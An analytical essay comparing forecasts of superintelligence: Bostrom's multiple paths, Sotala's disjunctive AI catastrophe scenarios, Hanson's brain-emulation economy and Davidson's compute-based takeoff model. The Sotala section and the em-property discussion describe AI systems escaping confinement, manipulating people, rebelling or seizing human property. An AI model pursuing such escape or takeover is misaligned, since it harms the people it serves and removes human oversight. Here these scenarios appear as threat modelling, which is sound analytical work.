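| Organisations | Little | Communication networks | Better institutions |

AI and emulation both need cheap computing, and emulation and interfaces both need neuroscience. No scientific or technical input is critical to all five paths, so the 40% example is too pessimistic for the whole list. In The Conversation, however, Bostrom assumes that scientific and technological progress continues and that no other disaster destroys humanity first. Every path depends on these conditions, so the chance that any path succeeds can be no higher than the chance that both hold.

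Funding is harder to classify. In a long economic slump, investors might cut spending on all five paths, which would then fail together. But the paths also compete for money and talent, so the success of one could reduce the chances of another. A boom in AI, for example, could draw researchers away from brain scanning.

One commenter on SRG 4 objected that "There aren't really many paths, and they are not independent." The commenter thought that organisations probably can't become much more intelligent than they already are, that enhancement and interfaces have limits too, and that only AI and emulation have a realistic chance. Another participant replied that a team of people using ever better AI tools has no upper limit, but a third pointed out that most of the superintelligence would then come from the AI.

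In the same example, removing three of the paths lowers the total chance of superintelligence more than linking the two that remain. If only AI and emulation can reach superintelligence, and each has an independent 30% chance, the total falls from 83% to 51%. If both also depend on cheap computing, with the same 40% chance that it arrives and 75% chance that each path then succeeds, the total falls to 37.5%. Bostrom himself thinks interfaces are unlikely to produce superintelligence, so counting five equal chances would be misleading even on his own account.

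Bostrom could reply that enhanced people or better organisations don't have to become superintelligent if they help to build machines that do. That makes the paths more useful, but also more dependent on each other. If AI is impossible, then enhancement doesn't support the argument when its only value is that smarter people will build AI.

### Sotala's "A or B or C"

The AI researcher Kaj Sotala applies similar reasoning to catastrophe in a 2018 book chapter. *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* begins with the usual story, in which a research group builds an AGI that becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. Sotala agrees with critics that this story depends on many specific details, so he looks for outcomes of the form "A or B or C could happen", where any one of them would be bad enough.

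Sotala argues that an AI might not need superintelligence to cause a catastrophe if it had one *crucial capability*, such as skill in cyberwarfare, biological warfare or manipulating people. It might not need to escape either, since its owners could release it to make money or because they trusted it. It could also remain officially confined while a company followed all its advice because the advice had never been wrong. A catastrophe doesn't require world domination either. Sotala defines a *major strategic advantage* as one that lets an AI threaten human society with a catastrophe, which could mean ten million or more deaths.

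He then combines these alternatives into scenarios. In one, companies and governments gradually hand over decisions to profitable AI systems until they depend on them. In another, many weak AIs rebel despite poor odds of success, because each expects that if it waits, a stronger rival will make those odds even worse.

A made-up calculation shows how far this answers the critics. Suppose the usual story has four steps, each with a 60% chance of happening if the previous steps do. The whole story then has a 13% chance (0.6⁴). Now give each of the last three steps an independent alternative that is equally likely and serves the same purpose. Each of those steps now has an 84% chance (1 − 0.4²), and the total rises to

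0.6 × 0.84³ = 0.36, or 36%.

The first step, building a capable AI, has no alternative here, so the total can't exceed 60%. Part of the increase comes from now including catastrophes in which no AI takes over the world, so the 36% isn't the chance of a takeover.

The alternatives may also overlap. In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, Sotala (2016) notes that an AI that had gradually gained power might later find a way to make itself far more powerful. This future would include two of his scenarios, but a risk estimate should count it only once.

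EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts two ways of combining risks. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimates the risk from power-seeking AI by assuming that six conditions must all hold, while the AI researcher Nate Soares lists several conditions that could each cause disaster. The EA Forum text adds that both approaches simplify, because a real disaster might occur if conditions 1 and 2 both hold, or if condition 3 holds alone. The calculation above has this mixed form.

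Listing alternatives also gives little guidance on how to prevent them. When a reader of *Some conceptual highlights* asked about countermeasures, Sotala answered that they depend heavily on the details of society and technology. For example, regulation might help if many companies were running their daily business with early forms of AGI, but that assumes a specific scenario.

### Conclusions that hold on several paths

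So far, the extra paths have served to make an outcome more likely. Authors can also use them to show that a conclusion doesn't depend on a particular technology. For this purpose, it doesn't matter how likely each path is, because an author only has to show that the conclusion would follow if the path succeeded.

In an earlier essay, also called *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2009) points out that people can easily copy a machine intellect, and that each copy starts with everything the original knew. A scenario writer might conclude that the population of capable minds could grow as fast as their owners could add computers. This holds for both ordinary AI and brain emulations, which are very different technologies, but not for biological enhancement, because each new person still has to grow up and learn.

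Biologists call this kind of check *robustness analysis*. Levins (1966) described it in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*. A faithful model of an ecosystem might need about a hundred equations and hundreds of measurements, so biologists use simpler models that are partly false. Levins proposed studying the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but make different simplifications. If they all give a similar result, that result probably doesn't depend on any one simplification.

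His own example was the claim that species in an uncertain environment evolve to live in a wider range of conditions. He tested it with one model with two separate habitats and another with a continuous range of environments. Both models made the simplification of ignoring genetics, so he added a third that included a simple genetic system.

The philosopher Michael Weisberg uses an even simpler case. In *Robustness Analysis* (2005), Weisberg considers a standard model of predators and prey:

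change in prey = rV − aVP

change in predators = baVP − mP

V is the number of prey and P is the number of predators. The prey multiply at rate r, the predators die at rate m, a is the rate at which predators catch prey, and b is the rate at which they turn captured prey into new predators. Setting both populations' rates of change to zero gives the average populations, P = r/a and V = m/(ab).

A pesticide that kills both species lowers r and raises m. Suppose a and b are both 0.1, and the pesticide cuts r from 1 to 0.8 and raises m from 0.5 to 0.7. The average number of predators falls from 10 to 8, but the average number of prey rises from 50 to 70, even though the pesticide kills prey too.

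In this model, the two populations also rise and fall in an endless cycle. When Weisberg adds a limit on how many prey the environment can support, the cycle disappears, but the pesticide still increases the prey relative to the predators. It also does so when the model limits how much each predator can eat. The pesticide's effect is therefore robust, while the endless cycle depends on the details of the simplest model.

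### Can the models all be wrong together?

The biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober objected to Levins's method in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building* (1993). As Weisberg explains their argument, agreement between models guarantees a true result only if we know that at least one of the models is true. If all are false, or nobody knows whether any is true, they may agree on something false. Takeoff scenarios are usually in this position. If every scenario leaves out the time it takes to build power stations, they could all wrongly predict a fast takeoff.

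Levins (1993) replied in *A Response to Orzack and Sober* that the two had misunderstood the structure of his argument. If the core shared by several models gives the same result with every simplification that could reasonably apply, then the result follows from the core alone. Biologists can rarely check every simplification, but checking a wider range gives them more reason to think that the core usually leads to the result. They still need observations to choose the core and to test its predictions.

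Weisberg similarly treats a robust result as a conditional statement that the result will follow if the core is present and nothing else interferes. Using this statement to predict a real event also requires showing that both conditions hold. On his account, comparing models helps to find the conditional statement, but the reason to believe it is earlier evidence that this type of model can represent the real world.

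Some supporters of robustness analysis make the stronger claim that agreement between independent models would be too great a coincidence if the result were false. Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, tests this idea by comparing models to bathroom scales. If several scales from different manufacturers all show that she weighs 300 pounds, she should believe them, because her weight causes the readings and the scales are unlikely to share a fault. But a real population of animals doesn't cause a model's output the way her weight causes a scale's reading. If several models with false assumptions agree, their agreement is surprising even if the result is true, so the result's truth alone can't explain it.

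A later reply, *Derivational Robustness and Independence*, accepts that the independence condition fails and that agreement alone can't establish the result, but maintains that robustness has some value as evidence. Levins's more modest claim withstands Harris's objection better because it doesn't require the models to be independent. The models share a core by design, and their purpose is to show which assumptions the result doesn't need.

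A takeoff scenario's core assumptions can be separated from the details that vary. In the example of copying minds, the core assumption is that capable minds run on computers whose owners can copy them and keep adding hardware. The route to such minds can be either AI or emulation, and if the conclusion holds for both, it doesn't depend on the choice between them. Whether owners can keep adding hardware remains an open question, and a third route that relies on the same computers wouldn't help to answer it.

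### The paths in 2026

As of 2026, AI is far ahead of the other four paths. Nobody has emulated a human brain, and neither embryo selection nor brain implants have produced people far beyond the usual human range. This fits Bostrom's 2009 view that brain-inspired approaches were more certain to succeed eventually, but that an "unnatural or hybrid approach" might get there sooner. In 2014 he said nobody knew which path would be first.

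AI's lead is only weak evidence for Bostrom's argument about many paths, because someone who had always believed that AI was the only workable path would also have expected it to lead. The lead also doesn't show that the other paths are impossible, since a slower one can still succeed later. It does suggest that one shared precondition, cheap computing, has been met so far, which is slightly encouraging for brain emulation. But it is little evidence about whether anyone can scan a brain in enough detail.

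AI's strong lead also means that the other paths add less to the probability of reaching superintelligence. If AI alone had a 90% chance of getting there, four other independent paths at 30% each would raise the total only to 98%. They would matter more if AI stalled, but how much more would depend on why it stalled. A permanent shortage of computing power would hold back emulation as well, whereas a flaw specific to today's learning algorithms might not.

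Bostrom's warning that the path matters has become more relevant. Developers now train very large neural networks with enormous amounts of compute and can't fully explain how these systems reach their answers. This is closer to the neuromorphic and brute-force approaches than to the mathematical one he preferred. In 2014 he wrote that massive amounts of hardware could, to some extent, substitute for deep mathematical insight. If this path leads to superintelligence, he will have been right that it would arrive, but its builders won't understand it as well as he hoped.

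## Hanson's scenario built on brain emulation

Bostrom counted whole brain emulation as one of five paths to superintelligence. The economist Robin Hanson assumes that it succeeds first and works out what kind of society would follow. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he calls an emulated person an *em* and expects ems to displace humans in most jobs, perhaps within a century. The book covers wages, cities, careers, romance and swearing, and Hanson derives nearly all of it from this one technology.

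### Why Hanson chose one technology

Hanson described an early version of the scenario in *If Uploads Come First* (1994). He wrote that most visions of the future are unclear because so many other changes may happen first, but he thought emulation would be a sudden change with clear consequences. He assumed that designing an intelligent program from scratch would be very hard, and that computers as powerful as a brain would exist long before anyone managed it. Engineers might still copy a brain, much as programmers can move old software to a new machine without knowing how it works. They would need to understand only the brain's small parts, such as cells and synapses, and record how those parts connect.

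This limited understanding makes forecasting easier. If nobody knows how the brain's larger systems work, nobody can redesign them much, so an em keeps roughly the motives and abilities of its human original. What economists and psychologists know about human workers then applies to ems too. An assumption such as "machines become very intelligent" provides much less basis for forecasting, since it doesn't specify the machines' motives, their cost or whether anyone can copy them.

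The psychiatrist Scott Alexander quotes a typical example in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016). Mental fatigue lowers a person's performance by about 0.1% a minute, and rest restores it by about 1% a minute. Hanson infers that ems will spend about a tenth of the working day on breaks, and that employers will design many tasks to last about an hour.

In *The economics of brain emulations* (2009), Hanson complained that technologists foresee particular technologies in some detail but then rely on amateur intuitions about society. As a remedy, he proposed in Scientific American's *When Simulations Replace Reality* that if nobody knows which technology will arrive when, we should define many scenarios, apply standard theory to each, and use betting markets to estimate how likely the technologies are. He therefore asks critics, in *My Questions For Bryan* on his blog Overcoming Bias, to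 grant the premise and check whether his forecasts follow from simple, widely accepted theory, a test his reasoning could pass even if the premise is unlikely.

### From copying to low wages

In a 1994 essay, Hanson imagines an em who works as a contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her, and she agrees because she thinks the copy's life would be worth living. The copy can start work immediately. If lawyers earn much more than an em needs, the copy could borrow the price of its own computer and repay the loan from its wages. Ems who accept this reasoning keep making copies until the wage falls to the lowest that any of them will take. A few willing ems are enough to cause this, since each can supply any number of lawyers.

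Hanson gave Gizmodo a formula for where the wage ends up:

wage = cost of running an em + (training cost ÷ number of trained copies) + premium

The premium is the extra pay needed to get two productive ems to compete for that type of job. Suppose the hardware costs $2,000 a year and training a lawyer costs $1 million. With 10,000 copies, training adds $100 to the cost of each, even if each works for only one year. A premium of $400 brings the wage to $2,500, far less than a human lawyer needs to live on.

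### Fast minds and a fast economy

An em can think faster by renting more hardware. Stalled chip clock speeds needn't prevent this, because neurons are slow and a brain does much of its work in parallel. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* describes a "kilo-em", which thinks 1,000 times faster than a person and lives through about 2.7 years in a day. An hour's flight would feel to it like more than 40 days, so Hanson expects ems to travel little between cities. Poor ems could retire by slowing down. In Alexander's example, running at human speed costs $100 a year, so an em with $10 invested at 1% earns enough, ten cents a year, to run at a thousandth of that speed indefinitely.

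Hanson's growth forecast depends on factories being able to make workers. In a common textbook model, output is

Y = K^(1/3) × L^(2/3),

where K is capital, such as machines and buildings, and L is labour. Doubling capital alone raises output by 26%, but doubling both doubles it. If firms can manufacture labour as easily as machines, the economy can grow about as fast as factories can reproduce themselves and their workers.

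Hanson estimates the em economy's doubling time in two ways. The first is based on how quickly machines can make more machines. Today's factories and machine shops take about one to three months to produce as many machines as they contain. Some 3D printers can already make half of their own parts in three days, so if the other half took ten times as long, a printer could copy itself in about five weeks. The second method assumes that growth will speed up by a factor similar to those that came with farming and industry. This gives a doubling time of between a week and a month, compared with about 15 years now. Hanson uses one month for the rest of the book, which means the economy would grow 4,096-fold in a year. He expects the whole era to last only a year or two, though an em running at a thousand times human speed would experience one or two thousand years.

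Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's, called this the book's "single craziest claim" in a review for Econlib (2016). He would be amazed if ems even doubled the present growth rate. He expects zoning laws, scarce resources and many other bottlenecks to hold back the economy, and slow humans would still have to do anything ems were bad at. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that obstacles also delayed farming and industry until people overcame them. He argued that a city or nation that removed the obstacles to an em economy might quickly dominate the world, so someone would have a strong reason to try.

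That is a good answer to zoning, but a weaker one to physical bottlenecks. If an economy can copy 99% of its equipment in five weeks but needs two years to build a chip factory, a chip shortage will soon limit its growth. The historical estimate is also weak because it rests on two earlier jumps. In *Caplan Debate Status*, also on Overcoming Bias, Hanson says that growth rates rose more than fiftyfold each time. A fiftyfold jump would cut today's doubling time to about three and a half months, while a one-month doubling time would require a 180-fold jump. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* questions whether extrapolating from past eras can tell us much about the next one. The case for faster growth is much stronger than the case for any particular rate. Even an economy that doubled every two years would be growing more than seven times as fast as today's.

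### What carries over to AI trained on data

The substitution test here is to replace the em with an AI trained on data, such as a large language model, and see which conclusions still follow. Hanson began a similar exercise when Caplan argued that owners would copy the most "robot-like" people and treat them as slaves, and that this would make at least 90% of the book's details wrong. Hanson replied that many of his results hold whatever the ems' personalities, including low wages, fast growth, the effect of traffic on the size of cities, and training a few ems and copying them many times.

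But he considered only the normal range of human personalities, and an AI may fall well outside it. One of his examples, how long an em can work before it has to retire, depends on how human minds age, so it may not apply to an AI. The table sorts the main conclusions by this stricter standard.

| Conclusion | What it requires | Does it hold for trained AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for a job falls towards the cost of running a mind | Cheap copies that can do the job, and competing suppliers | Yes, for jobs AI can do |
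| Employers train one worker and copy it | Copying | Yes |
| Temporary copies do short tasks | Copying | Yes, but the one-hour length comes from human fatigue |
| Minds run at different speeds, and fast ones find travel slow | Minds that run as software | Yes |
| The economy doubles in weeks or months | Cheap copies that can also do physical work | Only with capable robots |
| Workers retire as their minds age | Human-like ageing | Not necessarily |
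| Copies form clans, fall in love and take holidays | Human personality | No |
| Humans live safely on their investments | Valuable assets, and workers who respect property | The income may; the safety may not |

The wage result needs fewer assumptions with AI than with ems, because a firm doesn't have to find a volunteer to copy, but it still depends on competition. Hanson noted in 1994 that a family of copies might recover the cost of training by limiting its numbers and charging more than each copy costs to run, as software companies do. A firm with the only capable AI could do the same. An em earns its own wage, however small, while an AI's earnings go to its owner. Hanson compared having loyal human-level AIs to owning a hundred slaves as skilled as yourself, in which case there would be hardly any point in working.

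The effect on human wages depends on how many jobs AI can do. The economist Tyler Cowen thinks many jobs will still require people and expects more leisure instead of mass unemployment. If he is right, wages could collapse in some jobs and stay high in others.

The growth result is harder to apply to language models. An em would inherit its original's ability to handle objects and could use it by controlling a robot body, while a language model might draft a contract perfectly and still be unable to repair a pipe. The podcast Justified Posteriors discusses an economic model with separate intelligence and physical sectors, in which output and wages level off no matter how much AI improves. For example, if a product takes an hour of thought followed by an hour of physical work, making the thought instantaneous only halves the time, and further growth requires faster physical work.

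Hanson expects humans to become rich in the em era because they start out owning everything, and their investments grow with the economy. He hopes ems will respect this wealth because they rely on the same legal and financial systems and have social ties to people. Caplan objects that ems would live through millennia in one human year. If each generation had a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the chance over 100 generations would be

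1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ = 0.39, or 39%.

Hanson replied that he had offered only a reasonable hope. That hope is weaker for trained AI, which might run as fast as emulations but would have no human past and no old friendships with the people whose property it could take. *Superintelligence 27*, a later part of the guide to Bostrom's book, lists inherited human values as a possible advantage of emulation, but adds that humans are often not very nice.

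### Would ems stay human?

Alexander doubts that ems would stay as human as the scenario describes, even if they came first. He argues that once engineers could adjust a mind in software, employers would suppress its sex drive, give it simulated stimulants and control its sense of reward. He expects ems to become inhuman "cogs" that think only about work.

In *Alexander on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replies that many human habits are useful at work. Breaks make even well-motivated people more productive, letting their minds wander helps them notice hidden problems, and workers who build relationships often do better than those who focus only on the task. He adds in his answer to Caplan that threats of pain seem to help only with routine physical labour. He also points out that men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850,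 and that we can still understand them by comparing them with ourselves.

Hanson challenged Caplan to check five random pages of the book. Caplan judged 80% of the claims wrong. Hanson's count, based on the details Caplan gave, was only 63%, and he said that half of those objections came from Caplan taking "robot-like" very literally.

Hanson has the better evidence about human workers, but all of it comes from minds that no employer could edit. He assumes that nobody understands the brain well, which would limit editing at first. But Alexander points out that ems would make brain research much easier, because researchers could try a change on thousands of copies and restore any that went wrong. Hanson's claims about love and leisure are therefore less secure than his claims about wages, even if emulation comes first.

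### When another technology comes first

Hanson expected ems to arrive before AI partly because of an informal survey. He asked AI experts how far their own fields had come towards human ability in the past 20 years, and they typically said 5–10%. At 5% every 20 years, going from nothing to human ability would take 400 years. Alexander objected that Hanson had set aside large published surveys in which AI researchers gave much earlier dates, and had not asked neuroscientists about emulation at all. Researchers were then still struggling to simulate a nematode worm. Alexander added that engineers usually build a machine before they understand its biological equivalent, as with the Wright brothers' first plane, which did not flap its wings.

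Events so far have favoured Alexander's view of the order. In *Welcome to the decade of Em* (2023), a forum user called Ozyrus applied the scenario to agents built on language models, which Hanson had not anticipated. In Metacast's podcast interview *Is AGI Far?* (2024), Hanson compared language models with human brains and old software systems. The episode outline in The Cognitive Revolution's *From Poetry to Programming* includes the prospect of full human-level AI in the next 60 to 90 years and the argument that chess and routine benchmarks poorly predict how AI will perform in the economy.

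In his preface to the paperback, posted on Overcoming Bias as *Age of Em Paperback*, Hanson gives at least a 5% chance that something like ems will be the first human-level machines and that his analysis will be mostly right. He argues that if the future deserves twenty books, one of them can cover a 5% scenario. This justifies writing the book, but a reader who wants to know what is likely to happen also needs analyses of other scenarios.

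The 5% figure also leaves out the parts of the analysis that don't depend on ems. The wage formula, for instance, can help predict what AI labour will cost whether or not anyone scans a brain. But readers may mistakenly carry over the parts that depend on ems having human minds, and assume that AI workers will want holidays or respect property because ems would.

If emulation arrives after capable AI, Hanson's original scenario would need more than a later start date. AI would already have made many kinds of labour cheap, so the first ems might have few scarce skills to sell. Investors would have less reason to pay for brain scans, and much of the rapid growth that Hanson attributes to ems might already have happened.

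## Davidson's model of takeoff from compute growth

In a 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson uses trends in computing prices, spending and algorithms to estimate how long a takeoff would last. He builds on an earlier forecast by Ajeya Cotra. Davidson hardly specifies the technology involved, unlike Hanson, who worked out a whole society from one technology.

In 2020 Cotra asked how much compute it would take to train an AI as capable as a person, and when a developer would be able to afford it. Nobody knew the amount, so she used several reference points from biology, and her method is called *biological anchors*. One anchor was the computation done by a human brain, and another was the computation done by all animal brains in evolutionary history. She compared a weighted average of the anchors with a forecast of the compute available each year, which gave a median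 date of around 2050. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which introduces a later model of the same family, traces the approach to Moravec, who in 1988 predicted AGI in 2010 and in 1999 moved the date to 2040.

### The gap between 20% and 100%

Davidson measures progress in effective compute, which he breaks into three factors:

effective compute in the largest training run = software × calculations per dollar × dollars spent

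"Software" here means the efficiency of the training algorithms. Because the factors multiply, their growth rates add, and extra spending can make up for a slow year in chip design.

The model's endpoint is an AI that can do all cognitive tasks. An AI counts as able to do a task if a firm could profitably put it to work on that task within a year. Davidson's median guess was that training such an AI with 2020 algorithms would take 10³⁶ calculations, about 300 billion times as many as the largest training run he cites, which used about 3 × 10²⁴.

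Davidson starts with AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their value in the 2020 economy. Such an AI could add about $10 trillion a year to world output, since about half of the current $100 trillion pays for human labour. Davidson's best guess was that AI able to do all of these tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as the 20% AI, though he thought anything from ten times to 100 million times was plausible.

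The evidence for a 10,000-fold gap is thin, and different sources suggest different sizes. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size might cover the gap, which would make it about 100,000-fold. Data on human brains suggest a smaller gap. People with 10% larger brains score about 5 IQ points higher, so a brain ten times larger would add about 120 points if the relationship held that far. A neural network ten times larger might need 100 times the training compute.

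But IQ puts all ability on one scale, and AI may be much better at some tasks than others. People have perhaps automated more than 80% of the mental work of 1700, most of which was in farming, with machines that are nowhere near able to do all of it. If AI is similarly uneven, it could automate 20% of mental work long before it can automate 100%.

Between the two lines, Davidson interpolates. With his best guesses, the model's code gives these thresholds:

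| Share of cognitive tasks AI can do | Training calculations needed (2020 algorithms) |
|---|---|
| 5% | 4 × 10³⁰ |
| 10% | 1.4 × 10³¹ |
| 20% | 10³² |
| 50% | 5 × 10³³ |
| 100% | 10³⁶ |

Going from 20% to 50% of all tasks therefore takes about 50 times more effective compute, and reaching 100% takes a further increase of nearly 200 times.

### How automation shortens the takeoff

Davidson expected effective compute to grow by about half an order of magnitude a year on average if people did all the research. A gap of four orders of magnitude would take eight years to cross at that rate. Growth is fastest at the beginning, because a developer can start using a larger share of the world's existing chips. When it can't increase its share any further, it has to wait for new chips or better algorithms.

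AI shortens the wait by doing some of the research. If it does half the tasks in a project, the human researchers can do twice as much of the other half, so output doubles as long as the AI keeps pace. If the AI does much more than keep pace, output rises further, but the human half limits the increase. In Davidson's formula, automating a share *x* of the tasks multiplies output by at least 1/(1 − *x*) and at most 1/(1 − *x*)³, so automating half multiplies it by 2 to 8. The exponent of 3 depends on how far extra work on one task can make up for too little work on another, and Davidson based it on economic data that he considered only weakly relevant.

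A simple calculation shows what this does to the eight years. Divide the gap into four tenfold steps, which would take two years each without AI's help. Suppose AI does 20% of the research during the first step, then 40%, 60% and 80%, and assume that all growth comes from research. With the smallest multiplier, the takeoff lasts

2 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.2 = 4 years.

Automation has halved the total, and the last two steps together take only 1.2 years.

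Davidson's full model includes delays that this sketch leaves out, which lengthen the takeoff to about 12 years without automation. Automation shortens it to 5 years. When he ran the model 10,000 times with randomly chosen inputs, the median was about three years. The median is shorter partly because AI research may be easier to automate than other work, so an AI that can do 20% of the world's cognitive tasks may already be doing 40% of the tasks in AI research.

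Davidson then adjusted the results for what he knew the model left out. His 2023 post on the report's lessons, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, gives the probabilities below, which assume that AGI arrives by 2100. He warned that they could easily change.

| Takeoff lasts less than | All cognitive tasks | Tasks in AI research only | All cognitive tasks, if AGI needs about 10³¹ calculations |
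|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 10% | – | – |
| 1 year | 25% | 10% | 40% |
| 3 years | 50% | 30% | 70% |
| 10 years | 80% | 70% | 90% |

The last column shows that takeoff is faster if AGI is easier to build. The gap can't be larger than the whole distance from today's systems to AGI, which would be shorter. Developers would also reach the start of the gap while still using a small share of the world's chips, so they could cross much of it just by using more chips.

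These durations describe the tasks AI could do, whether or not people use it for them. If people keep AI under control, Davidson expected AI to take about ten years to go from actually doing 20% of economic tasks to doing more than 95%, because firms adopt new technology slowly and workers resist being replaced. He thought the step from AGI to superintelligence would probably take less than a year unless people deliberately slowed it down.

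### What the model needs from the hardware

Much of the model would still apply if the hardware changed. A photonic chip would simply raise the number of calculations per dollar. The model's claims that partial automation speeds up research and that the remaining human tasks slow it down don't involve chips.

The numbers in the model are less general, because Davidson took them from the history of existing industries. He estimated that each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research had produced roughly five doublings of calculations per dollar. Like Wright's law, this makes progress depend on effort rather than time, but the ratio could be very different for a new kind of chip. Few of the new chips would exist at first, so a developer also couldn't speed through the first part of the gap by taking a larger share of the world's stock.

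Other assumptions depend on the type of AI. Davidson assumes that some amount of compute would have been enough to train AGI with 2020 algorithms, that better algorithms only lower this amount, and that ability rises continuously with effective compute. These assumptions suit neural networks, which have improved fairly predictably as developers trained them with more compute, but not brain emulation, which requires a brain scan however much compute is available. So Davidson assumes that developers will build AGI by improving and enlarging existing systems, though he doesn't describe the AI in any detail.

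He also relies on AI being much cheaper to run than to train. By his estimates, one copy of a human-level AI needs about 10¹⁶ calculations a second. If training takes 10³⁶ calculations over four months, or about 10⁷ seconds, the same hardware can afterwards run

10³⁶ ÷ 10⁷ ÷ 10¹⁶ = 10¹³ copies,

or ten trillion. A technology that was cheap to develop but expensive to run would supply far fewer researchers, and takeoff after that point would be slower.

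The model doesn't account for AI's need for data. If AI can learn some tasks only from records that don't exist yet, or by practising in the physical world, extra compute may not help much. Davidson listed this omission among the model's limitations and expected that gathering data would make takeoff somewhat slower.

### If ability arrives in a jump

A jump in ability shortens takeoff, but how much depends on when it happens. Suppose a new training method gives a laboratory a hundredfold gain overnight. In the four-step example, a gain at the 20% mark removes the first two steps and leaves a takeoff of 1.2 years. The same gain halfway through removes the last two steps, which AI would have sped up anyway, and leaves a takeoff of 2.8 years.

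AI's abilities could also jump at some level of compute. For example, AI might be nearly useless until it reaches the full compute requirement, and then be able to do everything. Takeoff would then be instantaneous, but no AI would have helped with the research beforehand. The last four orders of magnitude would therefore take eight years instead of four, and AGI would arrive four years later than in the smooth case. Davidson found a similar trade-off in his full model, where shortening takeoff by two years delays AGI by three if the difficulty of building AGI stays the same.

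This only works if whatever changes the length of takeoff changes nothing else. For example, a shortage of good data on difficult tasks could slow takeoff, but it might also lead disappointed investors to spend less, which would delay AGI.

Davidson put the chance of a large jump near the human level, meaning more than ten years' worth of earlier progress at once, at about 6%. He put the chance of a takeoff in under a year at about 15% if progress is continuous, and 25% once he allowed for jumps. A scenario with a very fast takeoff therefore doesn't have to include a sudden breakthrough.

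### Does the structure decide the answer?

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander describes the blogger nostalgebraist's objection that Cotra's whole biological anchors model was a wrapper around the assumption that Moore's law continues indefinitely. If computing gets cheaper forever, a developer can eventually afford any amount of it, even enough to simulate the evolution of animal life. On this view, the anchors affect only how long that takes.

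Alexander replies that continued progress in computing is one of many background assumptions, like the assumption that no meteor hits the Earth first. Given these assumptions, he argues, the model is still useful because it calculates a date. Holden Karnofsky, who had written a popular summary of the method, agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard, but in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* he defended it as a way to set limits on the date. Cotra's method allows that no amount of compute may be enough, so the arrival of AI isn't quite guaranteed.

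Nostalgebraist has a good argument against using the model to show that AI will arrive, since that conclusion comes mostly from the assumptions. The replies defend the model better on when AI will arrive, but that result also depends mostly on one or two numbers. Alexander puts the gap between 2020's AI and AGI at about twelve orders of magnitude. Closing it takes 21.6 years if effective compute grows 3.6 times a year, as Cotra and Davidson expected, and 11.7 years at the 10.7 times a year that Alexander reports for the period since. Misjudging the required compute by a factor of ten moves the date by less than two years at either rate. The growth rate therefore matters much more than the choice of anchor, and Alexander grants that nostalgebraist's criticism of complicated models that depend on a few guesses was right in spirit.

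Most changes to the settings of Davidson's model move the date of takeoff but leave a sharp acceleration near the end. The acceleration disappears if the model assumes that extra researchers add almost nothing, or that the tasks AI can't do hold back everything else. Someone who believes either assumption will reject the model's main result, however carefully Davidson estimated the other inputs.

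The interpolation also has the odd effect that raising the requirement for the hardest tasks lowers it for the easiest ones. Suppose new evidence shows that the hardest tasks need 10³⁹ calculations instead of 10³⁶, while 20% of tasks still need 10³². The formula stretches the whole scale, so the requirement for 5% of tasks falls by a factor of 12. The surge in investment that the model assumes when AI can do 6% of tasks then comes about two and a half years earlier. An author who uses the model for the early part of a scenario should set these early thresholds separately.

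Yudkowsky objected to Cotra's method because he distrusted its anchors and expected a new approach to AI that no forecast of steadily improving algorithms could represent. He also argued that AI would arrive before Cotra's date, because if existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find a better one first. Alexander concludes that no such approach had emerged by early 2026, but that Yudkowsky was right to expect earlier dates, because existing methods improved faster than Cotra had assumed.

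### How the 2023 figures have held up

Davidson's simulations gave a median date of 2043 for AI that could do all cognitive tasks, and a 10% chance that it would come before 2030. In 2025, John Crox compared the model's inputs with data from Epoch AI. According to Alexander, entering Epoch's figures moves the model's date for AGI to 2030.

Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and the price of computing, and most of their error was in algorithms. They expected algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, while Epoch's figure is 3. On a logarithmic scale, this accounts for about three quarters of the difference between their 3.6-fold annual growth in effective compute and Epoch's 10.7-fold. Most of the rest comes from physical compute, where Epoch's figure also happens to be 3.6 times a year.

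Faster growth shortens the takeoff as well. Not counting any help from AI, closing a 10,000-fold gap takes 7.2 years at the old rate and 3.9 years at the new one. Nobody has yet been able to test Davidson's estimate that AI will take three years to go from being able to do 20% of tasks to 100%, and he expected that share to be hard to measure. His probabilities are best read as a record of what the trends implied in 2023.

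Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model, and she relied mostly on one paper about image recognition. She then assumed slower progress for AGI, partly because researchers can't directly optimise a system that nobody has built. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised her for using single values for such uncertain rates, which made the forecast look too certain. Davidson's random sampling partly addresses this, but only helps if the sampled range includes the true value.

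### How fast algorithms improve

The table compares several estimates of algorithmic progress. The last column shows how long it would take to close a 10,000-fold gap without help from AI if physical compute grew 3.6-fold a year.

| Estimate | Time for the compute needed to halve | Efficiency gain per year | Years to cross the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra and Davidson's assumption for AGI | 30 months | 1.3× | 5.9 |
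| Six areas of computing, 2013 review | 13–36 months | 1.3–1.9× | 4.8–6.1 |
| Image recognition, OpenAI | 16 months | 1.7× | 5.1 |
| Commercial optimisation software, 1996–2017 | 13 months | 1.9× | 4.8 |
| Image recognition, Epoch AI | 10 months | 2.3× | 4.4 |
| Epoch AI's figure in Alexander's comparison | 7.6 months | 3.0× | 3.9 |

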